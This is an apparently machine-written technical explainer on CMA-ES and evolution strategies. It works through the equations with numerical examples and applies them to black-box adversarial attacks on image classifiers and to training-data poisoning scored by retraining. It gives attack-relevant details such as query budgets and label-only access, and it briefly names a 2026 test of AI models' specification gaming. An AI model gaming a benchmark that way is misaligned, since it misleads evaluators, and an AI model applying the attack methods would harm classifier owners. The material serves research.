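# CMA-ES and evolution strategies for finding adversarial inputs and corrupted training data, and the cost of retraining a network for every candidate

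## What is an evolution strategy, and what does it cost to score a candidate?

Evolution strategies are search methods for finding good inputs to a function whose formula is unavailable. An evolution strategy samples random trial points around a centre, scores each one, and moves the centre towards the points that scored best. The best-known evolution strategy is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, which also adjusts how far its samples spread in each direction. Engineers first used evolution strategies in the 1960s to shape physical objects such as nozzles. Machine-learning researchers have since used them to find small changes to an image that make a trained neural network misclassify it, and to find changes to training images that spoil the network trained on them. The search method is much the same in both cases, but scoring a trial point takes roughly a million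 times more computation in the second, because each one requires retraining a network.

### Black-box optimisation

An image classifier is a neural network that maps the pixel values of an image to a list of probabilities, one for each class. Its output depends on numerical parameters, often millions of them, which developers set by gradient descent. They measure the network's error on training images with a loss function and compute the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. They then move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. This requires having the network's formula and being able to differentiate it.

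Often a searcher has no such formula. A company may sell access to a classifier but keep its parameters private. An engineering simulation may come as an executable without source code, as Auger and Hansen (2013) point out in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*. Even an available gradient may be useless if the function is noisy or very irregular. The searcher can still choose a point and evaluate the function there. A function that can only be used this way is a black-box objective, and black-box optimisation is the search for points where its value is as low, or as high, as possible.

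Some of the vocabulary comes from biology. A candidate is one point that the search proposes, usually a list of *n* real numbers, and its fitness is the number used to rank it against other candidates. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial by one of the inventors of CMA-ES, treats lower fitness as better, so a searcher who wants high values flips the sign. In each round, called a generation, the search samples λ candidates from a probability distribution, evaluates them all, and uses their fitness to update the distribution. The number of candidates, λ, is the population size.

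Hansen defines the cost of a search as the number of function evaluations it makes. This works well for comparing two algorithms on the same problem. It is much less informative across different problems, because an evaluation may take a millisecond or several hours.

### The (1+1)-ES and the one-fifth rule

In the simplest evolution strategy, one parent produces one mutant per generation, and the better of the two survives. Hence the name (1+1)-ES. The algorithm stores only the current point *m* and a step size σ, the overall scale of its random moves. Each generation has four steps:

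1. Draw a vector *u* of *n* independent random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Form the candidate *m′* = *m* + σ*u*.
3. Evaluate *f*(*m′*). If it is no worse than *f*(*m*), the candidate replaces *m*; otherwise discard it.
4. After a success, multiply σ by a factor γ greater than 1. After a failure, multiply σ by γ^(−1/4), which makes it slightly smaller.

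*Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) uses this algorithm against image classifiers and lists it with γ = 2, so a success doubles the step size and a failure multiplies it by about 0.84.

This example minimizes the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*² + *y*², which has its minimum of 0 at the origin. The search starts at (3, 2), where *f* = 13, with σ = 1. The table shows four generations. The random draws are invented but typical in size.

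| Generation | σ | Draw *u* | Candidate | *f* | Outcome | New σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | (−0.8, −0.5) | (2.20, 1.50) | 7.09 | keep | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | (0.4, −1.1) | (3.00, −0.70) | 9.49 | discard | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.68 | (−1.5, 0.3) | (−0.32, 2.00) | 4.12 | keep | 3.36 |
| 4 | 3.36 | (0.6, 0.9) | (1.70, 5.03) | 28.19 | discard | 2.83 |

Five evaluations, counting the starting point, bring *f* down from 13 to 4.12. In generation 3, the *y* coordinate moves away from the optimum, from 1.50 to 2.00, but the improvement in *x* outweighs this, so the algorithm keeps the candidate. It compares only the *f* values of the two points and keeps the better point, without determining which coordinate helped.

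After four generations, the step size σ has nearly tripled, from 1 to 2.83. For this function, we can calculate the chance that a random candidate improves on the current point. It was about 44 percent at the starting point (3, 2) and is now about 18 percent at (−0.32, 2.00). The adjustment in step 4, known as the one-fifth success rule, moves this chance towards 20 percent. One success multiplies σ by γ, and four failures each multiply it by γ^(−1/4), which cancels the increase exactly. The step size therefore stays level on average when one candidate in five succeeds, grows when successes are more common, and shrinks when they are rarer.

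A high success rate usually means the steps are too small. On a smooth function, about half of all very small random moves lead downhill, but each gains almost nothing. Very large moves overshoot and nearly always fail. Ingo Rechenberg, who derived the rule, called the useful range in between the "evolution window". As Beyer and Schwefel (2002) recount in their survey *Evolution strategies*, he worked out the best success probability for two idealised functions with many variables. It was about 0.27 for the sphere, the many-variable version of the function in the table, and about 0.184 for the corridor, a straight slope between walls. The rule uses one fifth as a compromise between these values.

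Under Rechenberg's original rule, the searcher held σ fixed for a number of generations, measured the share of successes, and then changed σ. For problems with 30 or more variables, Beyer and Schwefel suggest counting over as many generations as there are variables, and they cite a recommendation to change σ by a factor between 0.85 and 1. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) explains that the version in step 4 came later. That version adjusts σ immediately after each candidate, so it needs no counter.

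The rule assumes that a small enough step will succeed more than one time in five, which can be false at a sharp crease in the function. The region of better points there can be a narrow wedge that random moves rarely hit at any scale, so the step size keeps shrinking and the search stalls at a point that is not an optimum. Auger and Hansen proved that the (1+1)-ES converges linearly from any starting point and any initial step size on functions with a single optimum and a regular scaling around it. Linear convergence means that, in the long run, the distance to the optimum falls by a constant average factor per generation. A neural network's output probabilities, as a function of the input pixels, are unlikely to meet those conditions.

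Using a single step size σ in every direction can also slow the search. If *f* is a hundred times more sensitive to *x* than to *y*, σ has to be small enough for *x*, which makes progress in *y* very slow. CMA-ES was designed largely to fix this problem.

### From wind tunnels to CMA-ES

Evolution strategies began as a procedure for laboratory experiments. Students at the Technical University of Berlin, among them Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, wanted to improve the shape of objects in a flow of air or liquid by repeatedly adjusting and measuring them. According to Beyer and Schwefel, the decisive experiment took place in June 1964 with a jointed plate in turbulent air. The students followed two rules. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and they kept the new setting if it was no worse than the old one. This worked better than changing one variable at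 a time or trying to follow the gradient from noisy measurements. The group later used the same approach to design a nozzle for hot water that flashes into steam. The resulting shape was unexpectedly good, and it took a while before anyone understood the physics behind it.

In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that a search restricted to small discrete changes could get stuck where all the neighbouring settings were worse, which led to the use of continuous variables with normally distributed changes. Rechenberg's 1971 dissertation gave the analysis behind the one-fifth rule and showed that progress per generation on his model functions is inversely proportional to the number of variables. This matters a good deal for images, which have many variables. Auger and Hansen credit Schumer and Steiglitz (1968) and Devroye (1972) with developing similar algorithms independently.

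Schwefel then introduced strategies with several parents and λ offspring per generation, partly because a computer with λ processors could evaluate the whole generation at once. Many specialists thought this wasteful, because the algorithm waits for all λ scores before it acts on any of them, and hardly any expert in the 1970s expected such computers to be on sale before the end of the century. The argument for parallel evaluation is much stronger now, especially when a single evaluation is slow.

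Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed CMA-ES at the same university, publishing a first version in 1996 and a full account in 2001. In the (1+1)-ES, the samples form a round cloud that changes only in size. CMA-ES also adapts a covariance matrix, so the cloud can stretch into an ellipse and turn to follow the function's contours. *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* (Hansen and Ostermeier, 2001) reports that, in simulations, adapting the matrix made little difference on perfectly scaled functions and reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of three to ten on moderately badly scaled ones. Where the scaling was very bad and the variables interacted, the reduction was usually several orders of magnitude.

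### Changing one input, or changing the training data

An evolution strategy needs only a list of numbers to vary and a score for each list. Attacks on neural networks can be set up this way at two stages. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes the training stage, when developers produce a model from data, from the deployment stage, when the finished model makes predictions on new data.

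At the deployment stage the network is fixed. An adversarial example, as NIST (2025) defines it, is a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. To search for one, Meunier and colleagues take an image *x* with true label *y* and look for a perturbation τ that maximises

*L*(*h*(*x* + τ), *y*), where no entry of τ is larger than ε in absolute value.

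Here *h* is the trained network and *L* is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. In their main experiments ε is 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The candidate is τ, and scoring it takes one query, which is one run of the trained network on one input. A searcher that can see the network's probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, can compute a graded fitness, which is far more informative than the predicted class alone, which is all that label-only access provides. Meunier and colleagues had the raw scores. They allowed up to 10,000 queries per image when any wrong class would do, and up to 100,000 when the network had to output one particular wrong class.

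Training-data corruption, which much of the literature calls data poisoning, happens earlier. The attacker alters training examples so that the network trained on them performs badly on clean data. Chaudhury and Yamasaki (2020), in *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations*, used CMA-ES to look for such alterations. They were more interested in why networks overfit than in attacking anyone's system. Their candidate is a set of small patterns, one for each class, that change between one and ten pixels in every training image of that class. The goal is to maximise

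*R*_clean(*h\**) − *R*_corrupted(*h\**), where *h\** is the classifier that minimises *R*_corrupted.

*R* is the error rate on clean or corrupted images. The condition on *h\** means that no existing network can score a candidate, because the candidate determines which network will be trained. Chaudhury and Yamasaki train a convolutional network from scratch on the data each candidate has altered, then measure its performance. Scoring a candidate this way is called a retraining evaluation. They say it makes each generation take a lot of computation, and they designed their fitness function to need fewer generations.

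The gap depends on the network and the training schedule, but a very lean case gives a fair lower estimate. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) strips down training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its fastest program goes through the 50,000 training images 9.9 times, or about half a million image passes. A training pass takes around three times as much compute as a query because it also computes gradients, so one retraining evaluation takes as much compute as roughly 1.5 million queries to the same network. A more ordinary schedule of a hundred passes through the data raises that to about 15 million. Training times have continued to fall, and the record used as the starting point for *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 test of AI models on this task, was 1.98 seconds. But faster hardware and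 leaner code also speed up queries, so they do little to close the gap.

Scores from retraining are also noisy. A fixed network normally returns the same output for the same image, but two training runs on identical data produce different networks, because they start from different random parameters and usually process the images in a different order. On clean data the effect is small. Jordan puts the typical standard deviation between CIFAR-10 runs at 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. Corruption can make it much larger. Chaudhury and Yamasaki trained a standard network, ResNet-20, three times on photographs of house numbers. With clean training images it reached 93.5 percent accuracy, give or take 0.9 points. After they altered one pixel in each training image, accuracy on clean test images fell to 31.3 percent, give or take 6.3 points. A search that trains one network per candidate can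 therefore easily rank two similar corruptions in the wrong order. Averaging over several networks multiplies the computation, which is already a million times greater than for a fixed network.

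## How does CMA-ES work, step by step?

CMA-ES describes its search distribution with a centre *m*, a step size σ and a covariance matrix *C*. In each generation it samples λ candidates, ranks them by fitness, and uses the better ones to update all three. It also keeps two running records of its recent moves, called evolution paths. The equations below come from Hansen's tutorial.

A small example alongside them minimizes *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*² + 25*b*², whose contours are ellipses five times as long in the *a* direction as in the *b* direction. (The coordinates are *a* and *b* because *x* stands for a candidate and *y* for a step.) The search starts at *m* = (5, 0), where *f* = 25, with σ = 1. *C* starts as the identity matrix *I* (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), which gives a round cloud of samples. As before, the random draws are invented but typical in size.

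### Sampling and ranking

For *n* variables, *C* is a symmetric table of *n* × *n* numbers. The diagonal entries set how widely the samples spread along each coordinate, and the others set how strongly two coordinates vary together. CMA-ES forms candidate number *k* as

*x*_k = *m* + σ*y*_k, where *y*_k is a random draw from N(0, *C*).

N(0, *C*) is the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix *C*. Its points of equal probability density lie on an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors of *C*, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The length of each axis is proportional to the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, the factor by which *C* stretches that direction. To draw a step, a program factors the matrix as *C* = *BD*²*B*ᵀ, where the columns of *B* are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix *D* holds the square roots of the eigenvalues.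 It then draws a vector *z* of *n* independent standard normal numbers and computes *y* = *BDz*. Multiplying by *D* stretches the round cloud of possible *z* vectors into an ellipsoid, which *B* then rotates.

The algorithm evaluates all λ candidates and sorts them. From here on it uses only their order, so it behaves identically on *f* and on any function that ranks points the same way. With two variables the default population size is six:

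| Rank | Step *y* | Candidate *x* | *f* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.7, 0.4) | (3.3, 0.4) | 14.89 | 0.637 |
| 2 | (−1.1, −0.3) | (3.9, −0.3) | 17.46 | 0.285 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.6) | (5.2, −0.6) | 36.04 | 0.078 |
| 4 | (1.2, 0.5) | (6.2, 0.5) | 44.69 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.7, −0.9) | (5.7, −0.9) | 52.74 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.5, 1.4) | (4.5, 1.4) | 69.25 | 0 |

The third candidate is worse than the starting point but still receives a positive weight, because CMA-ES compares candidates only with others from the same generation, not with the old centre as the (1+1)-ES does. This helps when scores are noisy, because one lucky score cannot hold the search in place for many generations.

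### Moving the centre

The better half of the population, μ = floor(λ/2) candidates, determines the new centre. The weight of the candidate with rank *i* is proportional to

ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln *i*,

scaled so that the μ weights sum to 1. Writing *y*₁ for the step of the best candidate, *y*₂ for the next, and so on, the algorithm computes the weighted average step ⟨*y*⟩ and moves the centre by it:

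⟨*y*⟩ = *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*_μ*y*_μ

*m* ← *m* + σ⟨*y*⟩

In the example, ⟨*y*⟩ = (−1.38, 0.12), so the new centre is (3.62, 0.12). There *f* is about 13.5, lower than at any of the six candidates. The three selected steps differ in *b*, and averaging cancels most of that difference. Their changes in *a* are mostly similar, so the average keeps that part of the move.

The effective selection mass measures how much averaging the weights do:

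μ_eff = 1/(*w*₁² + … + *w*_μ²)

The effective number of selected candidates, μ_eff, equals 1 if the best candidate has all the weight and μ if all selected candidates have equal weight. Here it is 2.03, so the weighted average reduces random variation about as much as an equal average of two points. Using only the best candidate would copy all its random errors into the centre. Averaging all six equally would ignore the ranking, and the centre would drift at random.

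### Learning the shape from successful steps

The example's function is much more sensitive to *b* than to *a*, so a round cloud suits it badly. To learn a better shape, CMA-ES turns each selected step into a matrix *yy*ᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of its entries, and takes the weighted sum:

*C*_μ = *w*₁*y*₁*y*₁ᵀ + … + *w*_μ*y*_μ*y*_μᵀ

For the three selected steps, the rows of *C*_μ are (2.19, −0.35) and (−0.35, 0.16). The cloud had a variance of 1 in both directions, but the selected steps have an average square of 2.19 along *a* and 0.16 along *b*. Sampling with this matrix as the covariance would tend to produce more steps like the successful ones.

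Three points are a poor basis for a matrix, however. Hansen reports that a single generation gives a reasonably reliable estimate only when μ_eff is about 10*n*, which is 20 here rather than 2. With 100 variables the problem is worse. The default settings select eight steps, which can span at most eight directions, so a matrix built from them alone would leave the search unable to move in the other 92. CMA-ES therefore mixes a small amount of the new matrix into the old one:

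*C* ← (1 − *c*_μ)*C* + *c*_μ*C*_μ

This is called the rank-μ update because the sum of μ such matrices generally has rank min(μ, *n*). The learning rate *c*_μ sets how quickly old information fades.

The steps in *C*_μ start from the old centre. Some related algorithms, including the cross-entropy method, measure from the new centre instead, so they capture how far the selected points lie from each other rather than how far the search moved to reach them. In the example, measuring from the new centre would give a variance along *a* of 0.28 instead of 2.19, because the two best candidates both moved a long way in the same direction and so lie close together. The cloud would then narrow in the direction where it should widen.

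Hansen demonstrates this on a uniform slope, using the best 50 of 150 samples with equal weights. The variance in the downhill direction grows when measured from the old centre, but shrinks by a constant factor every generation when measured from the new one. Measuring from the new centre can therefore make the search stop on a slope with no optimum nearby. The difference becomes small with very large populations and a wide initial distribution, but these are rarely practical when each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

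The matrix *C* should eventually match the contours of the function. For a quadratic function, Hansen takes the ideal *C* to be the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, up to a constant factor. Sampling with this matrix is equivalent to searching a function with spherical contours using equal spread in every direction. Intuition and experiments support this choice, though he notes that a rigorous proof is missing.

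Removing the adaptation shows how much it contributes. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the algorithm on BBOB, a standard collection of 24 test functions. A version with a fixed round cloud did well on the sphere and poorly on elongated ellipsoids. A version that adapted only the diagonal of *C* did well on an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes but failed once the ellipsoid was rotated, because a diagonal matrix can stretch the cloud only along those axes.

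### The evolution path

The rank-μ update loses some information. A step *y* and its opposite −*y* give the same matrix *yy*ᵀ, so *C*_μ cannot distinguish a search that moves steadily in one direction from one that jumps back and forth. CMA-ES recovers the sign by keeping a fading sum of the centre's moves, the evolution path *p*_c, which starts at zero:

*p*_c ← (1 − *c*_c)*p*_c + √(*c*_c(2 − *c*_c)μ_eff) ⟨*y*⟩

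Moves in the same direction add up, and opposing moves cancel. The square-root factor scales the path so that, if selection were random, it would settle to the same distribution as a single sampled step. With 100 variables and default settings, steady movement can make the path about seven times longer than it would be under random selection, and constant reversals can make it about seven times shorter.

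The rank-one update adds the path to the matrix. The full update is

*C* ← (1 − *c*₁ − *c*_μ)*C* + *c*₁*p*_c*p*_cᵀ + *c*_μ*C*_μ.

In the example, *c*_c = 0.625, *c*₁ = 0.155 and *c*_μ = 0.058. The path becomes (−1.82, 0.16), and the new *C* has rows (1.43, −0.07) and (−0.07, 0.80). The cloud is now 1.34 times as long as it is wide and tilts about six degrees away from the *a* axis. The ideal cloud would be five times as long as it is wide, with no tilt, so one generation has stretched the cloud a little in roughly the right direction.

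The path added about four times as much variance along *a* as the selected steps did. According to Hansen, the path is particularly important in small populations, where each generation contains little information, and the rank-μ update is more important in large ones. Without the path, CMA-ES with a small population would still adapt to a long valley, but much more slowly.

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (Arabas, Stelmaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) expands the update of *C* into a single sum over all past generations. The sum contains every selected step, every evolution path and the initial identity matrix. Each generation multiplies the older terms by 1 − *c*₁ − *c*_μ, so their weight shrinks over time.

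This also lets the program sample without storing *C*. It keeps the old steps and paths, multiplies each by its own random normal number and a weight that shrinks with age, and adds them up. With the full history, the result has exactly the same distribution as a draw from N(0, *C*). On a badly scaled quadratic with 30 variables, a history of 60 generations gave sample clouds of nearly the same shape as those from the full matrix. With only 10 generations, the search progressed quickly at first and then stalled.

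### Controlling the step size

Changes to *C* also change the overall size of the cloud, but usually too slowly. On the sphere function, a well-tuned evolution strategy should shrink its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every *n* evaluations. The learning rates for *C* are too low to shrink them that fast when μ_eff is much smaller than *n*, as it is by default in all but the smallest problems. Separate step-size control is less necessary with large populations. For example, Arabas and colleagues fixed σ at 1 and used 120 candidates per generation on their 30-variable quadratic, and the search still converged.

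CMA-ES controls σ with a second evolution path, *p*_σ:

*p*_σ ← (1 − *c*_σ)*p*_σ + √(*c*_σ(2 − *c*_σ)μ_eff) *C*^(−1/2)⟨*y*⟩

The factor *C*^(−1/2), calculated from the matrix that produced the samples, undoes the stretching of the cloud so that a step of typical size counts equally in every direction. If selection were random, the length of this path would average E‖N(0, *I*)‖, the mean length of a vector of *n* standard normal numbers. That is slightly less than √*n*, and 1.25 for two variables. The algorithm compares the actual length with this value:

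σ ← σ · exp((*c*_σ/*d*_σ)(‖*p*_σ‖/E‖N(0, *I*)‖ − 1))

Here *d*_σ is a damping constant near 1. σ increases when the path is longer than expected, because successive moves point the same way and fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance. σ decreases when the path is shorter than expected, because the moves cancel each other, usually as the search jumps back and forth across the optimum. When the path has its expected length, successive moves are roughly perpendicular and σ stays the same.

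In the example, *p*_σ = (−1.64, 0.15). Its length is 1.64, which is greater than 1.25, so σ rises from 1 to 1.10. CMA-ES will sample the next generation around (3.62, 0.12), with a standard deviation of 1.32 along the long axis of the cloud and 0.98 along the short one.

If σ starts far too small, every move points the same way, and *C* could stretch rapidly when σ should grow instead. To guard against this, Hansen leaves ⟨*y*⟩ out of the update to *p*_c in any generation where *p*_σ is more than roughly 1.4 + 2/(*n* + 1) times its expected length. The algorithm then also adds *c*₁*c*_c(2 − *c*_c)*C* to the new matrix to make up for the missing variance.

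Step-size control has a weakness that matters for retraining evaluations: under very heavy noise, the path-length rule drives σ towards zero even though the best step size is still positive. Hansen (2008) describes this problem in *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation*. His alternative evaluates two extra points, one slightly ahead of the new centre in the direction of its last move and one the same distance behind. If the point ahead scores better, σ increases; otherwise it decreases. For noisy functions he also biases this method towards larger steps. In his tests neither method was clearly better, and their speeds seldom differed by more than a factor of two. Two extra evaluations add little work when the population is large, but with six candidates they increase the number of retraining runs by a third.

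### Default settings

The user has to choose only the starting centre and the initial σ. Hansen advises setting them so that the optimum probably lies within 3σ of the centre in every coordinate. If each variable has the same search range, σ can be 0.3 times its width. Formulas supply everything else:

| Setting | Default | *n* = 2 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 4 + floor(3 ln *n*) | 6 | 10 | 17 |
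| μ | floor(λ/2) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| μ_eff | 1/(*w*₁² + … + *w*_μ²) | 2.03 | 3.17 | 5.10 |
| *c*_σ | (μ_eff + 2)/(*n* + μ_eff + 5) | 0.446 | 0.284 | 0.064 |
| *d*_σ | 1 + 2 max(0, √((μ_eff − 1)/(*n* + 1)) − 1) + *c*_σ | 1.446 | 1.284 | 1.064 |
| *c*_c | (4 + μ_eff/*n*)/(*n* + 4 + 2μ_eff/*n*) | 0.625 | 0.295 | 0.039 |
| *c*₁ | 2/((*n* + 1.3)² + μ_eff) | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.00019 |
| *c*_μ | min(1 − *c*₁, 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff)/((*n* + 2)² + μ_eff)) | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.00063 |

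The default population size grows very slowly with the number of variables. A search over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image uses 28 candidates. The learning rates for the matrix, *c*₁ and *c*_μ, fall roughly as 1/*n*² because *C* has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 separate entries to learn. The matrix degenerates if these rates are too high, and learning is needlessly slow if they are too low.

Hansen recommends leaving these formulas unchanged, with two exceptions. Users can raise λ, which makes the search more thorough but slower, and on noisy functions they can lower the leading factor of 2 in *c*₁ and *c*_μ. He advises against reducing λ below the default, even when each evaluation takes a lot of compute.

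The worked example gives no weight to candidates ranked in the lower half. Since 2016, Hansen's default version has given them negative weights in the matrix update, but not in the update of the centre. The steps to these candidates subtract variance from *C*, so the cloud narrows in directions that led to bad candidates. The algorithm rescales each of these steps to a standard length and limits the total negative weight, so no variance can fall to zero or below.

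With the default negative weights, the example's new *C* would have rows (1.48, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.75). The cloud would be 1.40 times as long as it is wide, rather than 1.34, and almost all the tilt would disappear. The worst candidate was far out in the *b* direction, and the simpler update did not use that information.

### Restarts with larger populations

CMA-ES can settle in a local optimum, a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. The default population suits functions with a single optimum but, as *Alternative Restart Strategies for CMA-ES* (2012) explains, is hardly large enough for functions with many. A larger population averages over more of the search space, so it is less likely to get stuck in minor local optima. It also requires more function evaluations per generation, and users seldom know in advance whether a function needs it.

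The usual approach is to start with a small population and double it after each failed run, a scheme called IPOP. With ten variables, the runs use 10, 20, 40 and then 80 candidates per generation. *Massively parallel CMA-ES with increasing population* (2024) describes IPOP as converging as fast as ordinary CMA-ES on simple functions and significantly faster on many complex ones. Later runs can also spread each generation over more processors, although total computation still grows.

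BIPOP refines IPOP by alternating between two kinds of run. One kind doubles the population, as IPOP does. The other uses a small population of random size and an initial σ up to a hundred times smaller than usual, which lets it explore fine detail. After each run, BIPOP chooses whichever kind has used fewer evaluations so far. De Nobel and colleagues rank it among the best-performing algorithms on the BBOB functions.

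### Deciding when to stop

Restarting requires a way to tell when a run has finished. Hansen recommends stopping a run as soon as it meets any of several conditions. One is that the best score has not changed over the last 10 + 30*n*/λ generations, and another is that the medians have stopped improving over a longer period. Others are numerical problems, such as steps so small that adding them to *m* has no effect in computer arithmetic, or a *C* whose largest eigenvalue is more than 10¹⁴ times its smallest.

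These tests accumulated over two decades without much checking. In *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES*, Tanabe (2026) examined 11 of the 15 tests in pycma, a widely used Python library maintained by the inventor of CMA-ES. He ran CMA-ES on the 24 BBOB functions with 2 to 40 variables and populations of 1 to 256 times the default size. He let each run continue after a stopping condition was met, so that he could compare the point where each test would have stopped the run with the evaluation at which the best score last improved.

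In one run with ten variables, the last improvement came at evaluation 4,536. `tolfun`, which tests for small differences between recent scores, would have stopped the run before that, at 3,580. A test for long-term stagnation would have let it continue to 7,000. Across all the functions, the full set of tests and `tolfunhist` alone, which uses only the best scores of recent generations, came closest to the ideal stopping point in most settings. This is the first direct evidence for combining many tests. But when there were many variables, `tolfun` and `tolfunhist` stopped runs too early more often than the other tests did, and Tanabe suggests tuning their thresholds.

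The `tolflatfitness` test was most often the first to stop a run. It ends the search immediately if the best candidate in a generation has the same score as the one three-quarters of the way down the ranking. An attacker with label-only access can easily trigger it, because if fitness records only whether the network's answer is wrong, and no candidate in the first generation fools the network, they all tie. Hansen advises reformulating the fitness function in such cases.

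Retraining a network for every candidate causes the opposite problem. Tanabe's test functions had no noise, but results vary randomly between training runs. By default, `tolfun` and `tolfunhist` stop the search only when differences in function value fall below 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹², far smaller than this variation. These two tests would almost never stop a search that trains networks, so it would need a fixed budget.

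### Keeping pixels within their limits

CMA-ES samples candidates from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, but pixel values have a fixed range and an attack usually also caps each change at ε. CMA-ES therefore needs a rule for candidates that break these limits.

The simplest rule is to discard such a candidate and draw another. Hansen considers this sufficient if the optimum is not too close to the boundary and the search has little trouble finding valid points. It does not work for images, because a single pixel value outside its range disqualifies a candidate and nearly every candidate has several. *Analysis of modular CMA-ES on strict box-constrained problems* (Vermetten, López-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the chance that a sample stays inside all its limits when the centre is a uniformly random point. For 3,072 pixel values and a σ of only 0.01, that chance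 is about two in a hundred billion.

Another option is to repair the candidate by moving each offending value to the nearest limit. Hansen warns against passing repaired points straight into the update equations, which assume that the steps came from N(0, *C*). A repair breaks this assumption and can make σ grow without limit or shrink too soon. He suggests evaluating the repaired point but keeping the original one for the updates, with a penalty for the distance between them:

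fitness(*x*) = *f*(*x*_repaired) + α‖*x* − *x*_repaired‖²

The constant α should make the penalty about as large as typical differences in *f*. The penalty makes the cloud less likely to drift far outside the limits, where repair would map many different candidates to the same point.

Vermetten and colleagues tested five kinds of repair, and no repair, on versions of the BBOB functions that return an infinitely bad score outside the limits. Leaving candidates unrepaired hurt performance slightly with five variables. It hurt much more with 20 variables and a random starting point, because many candidates were invalid and the algorithm could not rank them against each other.

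Moving values to the nearest limit worked better on average than doing nothing, though not on every function. Repairs that moved a value far, to the opposite limit or a random position, tended to do worse than those that moved it less. The problem was clearest on a slope whose optimum lies in a corner of the allowed region. A good candidate just outside the corner landed far from the centre, the update counted this as a very long successful step, and σ kept rising. An image attack has the same geometry if the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε.

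### What current implementations add

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to CMA-ES, mostly one at a time and in separate programs. De Nobel and colleagues put many of them into one program, ModCMA. Its 14 interchangeable modules cover sampling, weights, step-size control, matrix updates, bounds and restarts, and they combine into 14,859,936 variants. One option samples steps in opposite pairs, *y* and −*y*, so that the candidates cover the space around the centre more evenly.

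To find out how much the choice matters, they ran an automatic tuning program on the five-variable version of each BBOB function, letting it also adjust numerical settings such as the population size and learning rates. They then measured the expected number of evaluations needed to come within 10⁻⁸ of the optimum on new instances of the same function. Tuning at least halved this number on every function, and often reduced it by orders of magnitude. On 12 of the 24 functions, the tuned version matched or beat every algorithm in a 2009 comparison. The largest gains came on functions with many local optima, several of which the default version rarely solved.

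An analysis of the tuning data suggests that the choice of step-size rule strongly influenced these gains, and that the standard path-length rule generally helped. The form of the matrix update mattered a lot on elongated functions but very little on some functions with many local optima, where the main difficulty is escaping a bad region. Negative weights were slightly harmful on average, although earlier benchmarks found them beneficial and Hansen's tutorial includes them by default. De Nobel and colleagues caution that these averages depend on which other options were switched on.

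The tuning program could run up to 50,000 complete searches for each function. That is practical for a formula with five variables, and perhaps for a small attack on a fixed network that will be repeated many times. When each evaluation trains a network, even one complete search takes a lot of computation, so we have to use the default settings.

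## Why can these methods work without a gradient?

Evolution strategies get information similar to a gradient by comparing points some distance apart. If the candidates on one side of the centre keep scoring better than those on the other, the function probably falls towards that side. This works even where the function has no slope, as long as the candidates' scores differ.

### Only the ranking matters

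CMA-ES uses fitness values only to sort the candidates. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the probability that a network gives to the correct class, and a generation has four candidates. The attacker could minimize the probability *p*, its cube, or the log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

| Candidate | *p* | *p*³ | Log-odds | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.80 |
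| B | 0.90 | 0.729 | 2.20 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.857 | 2.94 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.941 | 3.89 | 4 | 0 |

The fitness values differ but their order is the same, so the centre, σ and *C* change in exactly the same way. With the same random draws, every later generation is also identical. This holds for any strictly increasing transformation of the fitness.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of minimizing *f*, *f*³ or *f* × |*f*|^(−2/3), which is the cube root of *f*. If *f* is *x*², the cubed version is almost flat around its minimum, while the cube root has a sharp point there and its slope grows without limit as *x* approaches 0. Ordinary gradient descent would become very slow on the cubed version and overshoot on the cube root, whereas an evolution strategy makes the same moves on all three functions.

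There are two practical exceptions. Stopping tests such as `tolfun` measure actual differences in fitness, so a transformation can change when a run ends. The penalty for candidates outside their limits is added to the raw fitness, so rescaling *f* changes how much the penalty counts relative to the fitness.

Ignoring the values also limits the speed of the search. *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (Toure, Auger and Hansen, 2021) points out that algorithms that only compare points can converge linearly at best. Methods that use gradients to estimate curvature can converge faster near a smooth optimum.

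### When every candidate ties

Ranking gives no information on a plateau, where all candidates have the same score. In the previous section's example, CMA-ES minimized *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*² + 25*b*² from (5, 0). Suppose the searcher could see only whether *f* was below 10, much as an attacker with label-only access to a classifier sees only whether its answer has changed. All six candidates had values above 14, so they would tie.

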